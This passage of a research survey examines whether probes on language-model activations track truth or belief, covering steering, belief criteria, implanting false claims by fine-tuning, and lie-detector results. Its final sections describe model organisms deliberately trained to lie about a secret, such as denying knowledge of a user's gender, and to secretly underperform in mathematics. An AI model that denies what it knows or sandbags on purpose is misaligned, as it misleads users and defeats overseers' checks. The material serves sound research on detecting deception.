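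Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, made a similar comparison for multiple-choice questions, using five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They placed each possible answer after the question, averaged the difference between the activations for the correct and incorrect answers over 50 questions, and used this direction to score the answers to new questions. They compared it with choosing the answer whose text the model found most probable. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the results for the three smallest models were:

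| Model | Most probable answer | Highest score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 66.5% |

The choice of contrast greatly affected accuracy. With a direction computed from correct answers and blank ones, Gemma's accuracy was only 27.6%. That direction mostly detects whether there is an answer.

On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 28.7–39.5% to 72.1–81.2%. Choosing the most probable answer is a weak baseline here, because models give popular misconceptions high probability. The right answer is often a denial, so 50 examples might be enough to learn how true answers are worded. The ARC direction did not transfer to TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues take this as evidence that models represent several kinds of correctness separately, but transfer would also fail if the TruthfulQA direction captured that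 dataset's style.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the activations contain more information about correctness than the models use in their output. But the probability of an answer's text is an imperfect measure of the model's own answer, because it depends on how common the words are and because a model that can see all the options may choose differently.

A probe's advantage shrinks when it is compared with a stronger baseline. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a classifier to predict a model's errors from everything available without its activations: the prompt, the answer's content and form, the token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and the consistency of its answers across repeated samples. They then measured how much adding a probe raised the AUROC.

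In one task, the models had to recall the official identifiers of hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if the identifier did not exist. The probe added 0.0016 AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0040 for Llama-3.1-8B. The identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.9826, which left almost no room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the probe added 0.0289 for Qwen and 0.0596 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.0387 when the classifier could also use the full text of Llama's reply. So the activations contained some extra information about errors, but much less than one would infer from the probe's accuracy alone.

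*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe for correctness with predictions based only on the prompt. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these predictions across all questions, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure ones. Results varied by 3.1 to 6.3 points between test folds, so neither difference is good evidence that one method is more accurate. Much of what looks like a model's knowledge of its own errors may be information about which questions are hard.

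Other models' activations also contain information about whether a model will answer a question correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this from the question. On a standard evaluation, probes that used the model's own activations did no better than probes that used another model's. A model may still have private information about its errors, but the evaluation could hide this advantage because models tend to get the same questions right. Questions on which they disagree would be a better test.

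Probes may be unable to detect some false answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between false answers that draw on associations the model has learned and false answers that have no such basis. Those with no such basis had distinctive activations and were easy to detect. The activations for those based on learned associations largely overlapped with the activations for correct answers, and standard detection methods failed. If a model recalls a wrong fact in the same way as it recalls a right one, a probe will usually classify the wrong answer as true.

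*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* gives a reason to expect probes to decode refusal better than correctness. A model decides whether to refuse a question, so something in its activations must encode the decision. Correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, and the model need not represent that relation. Lies are more like refusals. A model that deliberately reports the wrong bit to a rival has to represent the correct bit somewhere, and Jayabahu's mixed probes could decode it even when every answer was false. The small gains in error detection are therefore weak evidence about lie detection.

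### What a model reports and what it does

A direction that controls what a model says may have little influence on how it acts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this for risk-taking in four open-weight models. They steered each model with the same vector at the same strength while it filled in a questionnaire about its attitude to risk and while it performed a task that involved taking risks. The two were in separate contexts, so neither could influence the other.

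They computed vectors in nine ways, and counted an effect only if it was larger than those of random directions:

| What the vector was based on | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk attitudes or of general personality | In 0 of 40 tests | In 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in the task | In all 16 tests | No more than random directions |
| Instructions specific to the task | Weak | Weak |

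Vectors based on descriptions could make a model call itself a risk-taker without making it take more risks. Vectors based on the model's choices could make it take more risks without making it call itself a risk-taker. Only vectors based on task instructions affected both, and this depended largely on wording. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions for superficial cues, mostly about quantity, the instruction-based vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while the choice-based vectors kept 74%.

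Their experiments also contain a real case of redundancy. Several sets of descriptions produced vectors that affected self-report, and each vector still worked after the researchers removed the directions from one other set. When they removed the directions from the other sets together, the vectors based on descriptions of risk kept just 7% of their effect. Testing one set at a time would have missed this overlap.

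These removals changed the steering vector before the researchers added it. Kocielnik and colleagues also removed directions from the activations while the steered model ran, which reduced the effects further. Even after a direction is removed from the vector, adding the vector can cause later layers to produce activity along that direction. Removing the direction from the activations can prevent this.

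Finally, they combined a vector that affected behaviour with one that affected self-report. This moved behaviour and self-report in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the sign of the self-report vector, the model reported one attitude and acted on the opposite in 77.4% of cases, up from 8.5%.

This is good evidence that self-report and behaviour can differ in these models, though steering may separate them when they would normally agree, and risk-taking is only one trait. Truth probes could have the same limitation. Researchers mostly validate them on statements and answers, and a direction that affects whether a model calls a bridge safe might not affect whether it sends a lorry across. Nobody has tested this for truth as Kocielnik and colleagues did for risk.

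### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt argues that researchers can't safely assume, as they often do, that pushing further along a direction produces more of the same effect, or that adding two directions combines their effects. One of his vectors steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, he found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

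Simple networks can behave in this way. Let ReLU(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, a common operation inside neural networks, and let s be the score along some direction. The function

f(s) = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2)

is 1 when s is 1, and 0 when s is 3. Shifting it to f(s − 2) gives 0 when s is 1, and 1 when s is 3. If f(s) triggers one task and f(s − 2) triggers another, pushing three times as far along the direction switches tasks instead of strengthening the first.

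Hewitt found his vectors by optimisation, so one could object that they are unnatural. He replies that averages of activations are odd too, and that vectors found by optimisation steer better. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes his examples. He accepts that some directions may have truly linear effects.

The objection still partly applies to truth probes, because an optimised vector may produce activations that no ordinary text would. Researchers can check this for a given truth direction by steering with it at several strengths, alone and together with other directions, and testing whether its effects scale with strength and add to those of the other directions.

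The answer also affects what Ghosh's percentages mean. When the effects of the directions add up, as in the log-odds example, an 11% reduction means the truth score contributed 11% of the persona's effect. If the effects don't add up, the shares need not total 100%. In the example with two copies of the truth, removing either copy changes 0% of the answers, although the answers depend entirely on the two together.

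## When would a probe's reading count as a belief?

In Ghosh's experiments, truth scores predicted the models' answers but had little influence on them. Whether such a score measures a belief depends partly on what a belief has to do. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who reported the failure on negated statements, argue that a probe's scores could match every label and be logically consistent without measuring a belief.

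### Why labels and logic are not enough

To train a truth probe, researchers need statements whose truth value nobody disputes, which rules out "We are morally responsible for our choices" and "France is hexagonal". Among undisputed statements, truth correlates with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks", and "true and in the style of Wikipedia". A probe for any of these would have done well on their datasets. Choosing statements carefully can remove some of these confounders, but removing all of them would require statements that nobody can label with confidence.

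Consistency requires no labels, but it excludes even less. For any statement x and any property P of that statement,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can be just as consistent as a probe for truth. If the probability that a claim is both is 0.7, the probability that it is false or not commonly believed is 0.3. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, the probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Usually they had just learned which statements contained a negation.

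Even a perfectly accurate probe might not report what the model believes. Suppose an investor's uncle is always wrong about whether a share price will rise. The investor can forecast accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the reversed predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his original ones. A probe can similarly turn a model's information into correct answers that the model never uses. The probe's probability also doesn't have to match the model's confidence. CCS has a lower loss when it assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to a pair of answers than when it assigns 0.6 and 0.4, however unsure the model is.

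Levinstein and Herrmann consider it largely an empirical question whether language models have beliefs. Some critics deny that a model could have any, since it only predicts the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about returns, but she needs beliefs about companies to get them. Tracking the truth could help a model predict text in the same way.

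### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | Requirement | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | High scores for settled facts that the training data cover well |
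| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and rewording doesn't change it | The same score for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | A direction found with numbers also works for cities |
| Use | The model uses it as a belief to decide what to write | Moving "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain |

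One requirement for belief is accuracy, because beliefs are supposed to explain why models perform so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. Another is uniformity, partly for convenience, since researchers can't do much with a representation they have to search for afresh in every sentence. A representation spread over several layers could also qualify if researchers learned to predict where each kind of judgement appears.

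Use is the hardest criterion to test, because a researcher who doesn't know what the model is trying to do can't say how a change of belief should affect its output. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they write different things from the same belief.

Truth directions partly meet these criteria. They are accurate on simple facts, and Bürger and colleagues' general direction also works with negation and with "and" and "or". Ying and colleagues found transfer between five kinds of statement, which is good evidence of uniformity, at least within those kinds. On use, Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed the model's verdict on a statement. The umbrella test is stricter, because the model has to act on the altered belief without being asked about it. Ying and colleagues' steering barely helped a model prefer correct answers, which suggests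 that a direction might pass the verdict test but fail the umbrella test.

The criteria also leave open whose belief the representation is. A direction that represents what the current speaker thinks could be coherent, uniform and used, and it would be accurate whenever the speaker was the well-informed default assistant. Herrmann and Levinstein apply their criteria at a single moment and do not decide whether a belief must also be stable over time. If it must, the direction that Lampinen and colleagues studied fails for claims about chakras, because those claims moved from one side of the direction to the other within one conversation.

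### The model and its characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot has no beliefs in the literal sense, but plays a character suggested by its prompt and the conversation so far, with no authentic voice underneath. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it never chose one. Similarly, the paper argues, the chatbot never settles on a single character but keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation.

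Shanahan and colleagues can still distinguish honest mistakes from lies by treating both as things a character does. Suppose a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final says that France are the champions. It is playing an honest character with outdated information, so it will give much the same answer each time. Made-up answers vary when the model answers the same question again. A deceptive character's answers may also be stable, but they should depend on the listener. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Von Klinski and colleagues' test for default belief relies on the same kind of behavioural evidence, since it samples several answers from the assistant.

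David Chalmers also starts from behaviour but is more willing to speak of something like belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. Under his definition, quoted in Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. This is deliberately undemanding, so even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. The quasi-agent is the thread of computation that carries one conversation's history forward, rather than the model's weights or a particular computer.

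Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain inverts the quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a context than a psychological state. This would be a serious problem if quasi-beliefs belonged to the weights, but they may belong to a conversation, in which case a different prompt could produce a different quasi-agent. A switch halfway through one conversation is harder to explain. The evidence on role-play is also less dramatic than Congdon suggests, since the model fine-tuned to play Darwin withdrew its claim about the aether when challenged and stayed in character.

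Much of this dispute is about words. On both accounts, we can predict a chatbot's answers from what its character believes, without a probe. A probe could add evidence about whether some assessment stays the same while the characters change. Jayabahu found one using mixed probes, which decoded the true bit just before the model lied. But that doesn't refute the role-play view, because playing a liar well also requires keeping track of the truth.

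A probe's reading is also narrower than the everyday notion of belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which people keep even while asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. In a neural network, the weights would encode the dispositional beliefs and the activations the occurrent ones. A probe reads activations, so it can detect only the occurrent kind.

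Chalmers adds that knowing which proposition a system represents isn't enough to show belief, since the system could believe it, want it or merely suppose it. This distinction is hard to draw with truth probes. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred from real facts to accurate statements about Frodo, which a reader accepts only within the story. The shared direction might mark whatever is taken as given in the current context, including but not limited to beliefs.

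### A sentence that every truth probe gets wrong

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can fully capture truth, however good its training data. He adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which states that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. Jansma's construction uses a sentence about the probe itself:

L: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

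Let L be the sentence "The probe's verdict on L is FALSE", and suppose scores above 0.5 count as TRUE and all others as FALSE. If the probe gives L a score of 0.8, the verdict is TRUE, which makes L false. If the score is 0.3, the verdict is FALSE, which makes L true. The verdict is wrong on either side of the threshold, so no probe can classify L correctly.

This is a paradox only if we assume the probe is perfect, although Jansma calls it one. With a real probe, anyone can look up the score and work out whether L is true. The probe misclassifies L, and retraining can't fix the mistake because L would then be about the retrained probe.

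Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 helps only a little. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", must have a value x equal to 1 − x, so x = 0.5 is consistent. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" should score 1 if its score is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no score is consistent. Jansma could avoid such sentences by allowing only claims whose truth varies continuously with the score, but the language then couldn't make exact claims about scores.

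Jansma also tried the attack on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. After training on 120 sentences, the probe classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly. Its scores for sentences like L followed no clear pattern. But it scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone was not the problem. Jansma calls this test only an illustration, and the proof doesn't depend on it.

The argument rules out a probe that is right about every English sentence. It applies equally to a nonlinear classifier, or to a human fact-checker whose verdicts a sentence can mention. It doesn't limit accuracy on claims about cities, chemistry or history that don't refer to the probe, which are the claims people want to check.

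It also doesn't rule out a perfect probe for belief. Suppose a probe outputs TRUE exactly when the model believes a sentence. If the model believes L, the probe outputs TRUE and the model has a false belief. If the model doesn't believe L, the probe outputs FALSE and the model fails to believe a true sentence. There is no contradiction, because the probe reports the model's state correctly in both cases.

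### Implanting false beliefs

To find out whether a probe follows belief or fact, researchers need a model that believes something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to create such models. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from the conceivable (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each one, they described a world in which it was true, and implanted it mainly in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

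- a system prompt, the most convincing of 20;
- AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to the model's weights;
- synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues then measured "belief depth", or how far an implanted claim behaves like real knowledge. One set of tests checked whether the model applied the claim without being asked about it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe a bakery's safety rules and estimate its maintenance budget. This is close to what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by use. The prompted and fine-tuned models mostly applied the false claims, but the models edited with AlphaEdit did not.

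In one test, the researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models usually defended it, except for some of the most absurd claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

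Truth probes gave similar results. Claims implanted by a prompt had activations unlike those of real knowledge, but the activations of claims implanted by fine-tuning often resembled them. The exceptions were again claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. Fine-tuning changed the probes' readings without changing the facts, so the probes were evidently not tracking the facts alone.

Familiarity could explain part of this result. After training on 40,000 documents, a claim about baking cakes at 450°F is no longer new to the model, whereas a system prompt leaves the weights unchanged. A probe that partly measures familiarity would therefore also distinguish fine-tuning from prompting. It is harder to explain by familiarity why the inverse cube law stood out after the same amount of training, unless the law stayed unfamiliar because it conflicted with the rest of the training data.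 The behavioural tests are therefore important because they identify the same claims as shallow as the probes do, without using activations.

### Models with secrets

Testing a lie detector requires a model whose statements differ from its beliefs. Researchers use "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. But a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or have learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney examined seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted their supposed lies.

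The 13 new models in the study, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, reason in writing before they answer. To make each one, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing a secret, collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt, had another model tidy them up, and trained on the result without the prompt. One model treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the gender but should deny knowing, and then denies it.

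The researchers kept only answers whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. The models had learned to produce such reasoning, so the researchers also tested some of the beliefs on new tasks that never mentioned the secret. Models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. Models that secretly underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including ones disguised as interview puzzles. These are tests of use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, and the results make it less likely that the reasoning was only a learned reflex.

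The table gives the detectors' median scores on these models and on models that a prompt had told to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

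The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether its last message was a lie. Its training examples include both liars who confess and liars who deny lying, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting which word the model answered with.

The two probes distinguished trained lies better than their balanced accuracy suggests, as both still had an AUROC of 0.75. Cooney set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and few of the lies scored above it. For example, a detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52.

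The probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave the models the gender secret in a prompt, before any training, the instruction-based probe was already near chance, so it probably doesn't suit this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secret, which suggests that the training caused its decline. The training could have changed how the model represents the lie, or weakened its representation of lying itself.

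The judge that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because of how the researchers had selected the answers. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

Verifying a belief is itself a kind of lie detection, as Cooney points out, so researchers can test a probe only on lies they can already expose in some other way. A probe would be most valuable for detecting lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning or behaviour, but nobody has labels for those lies.
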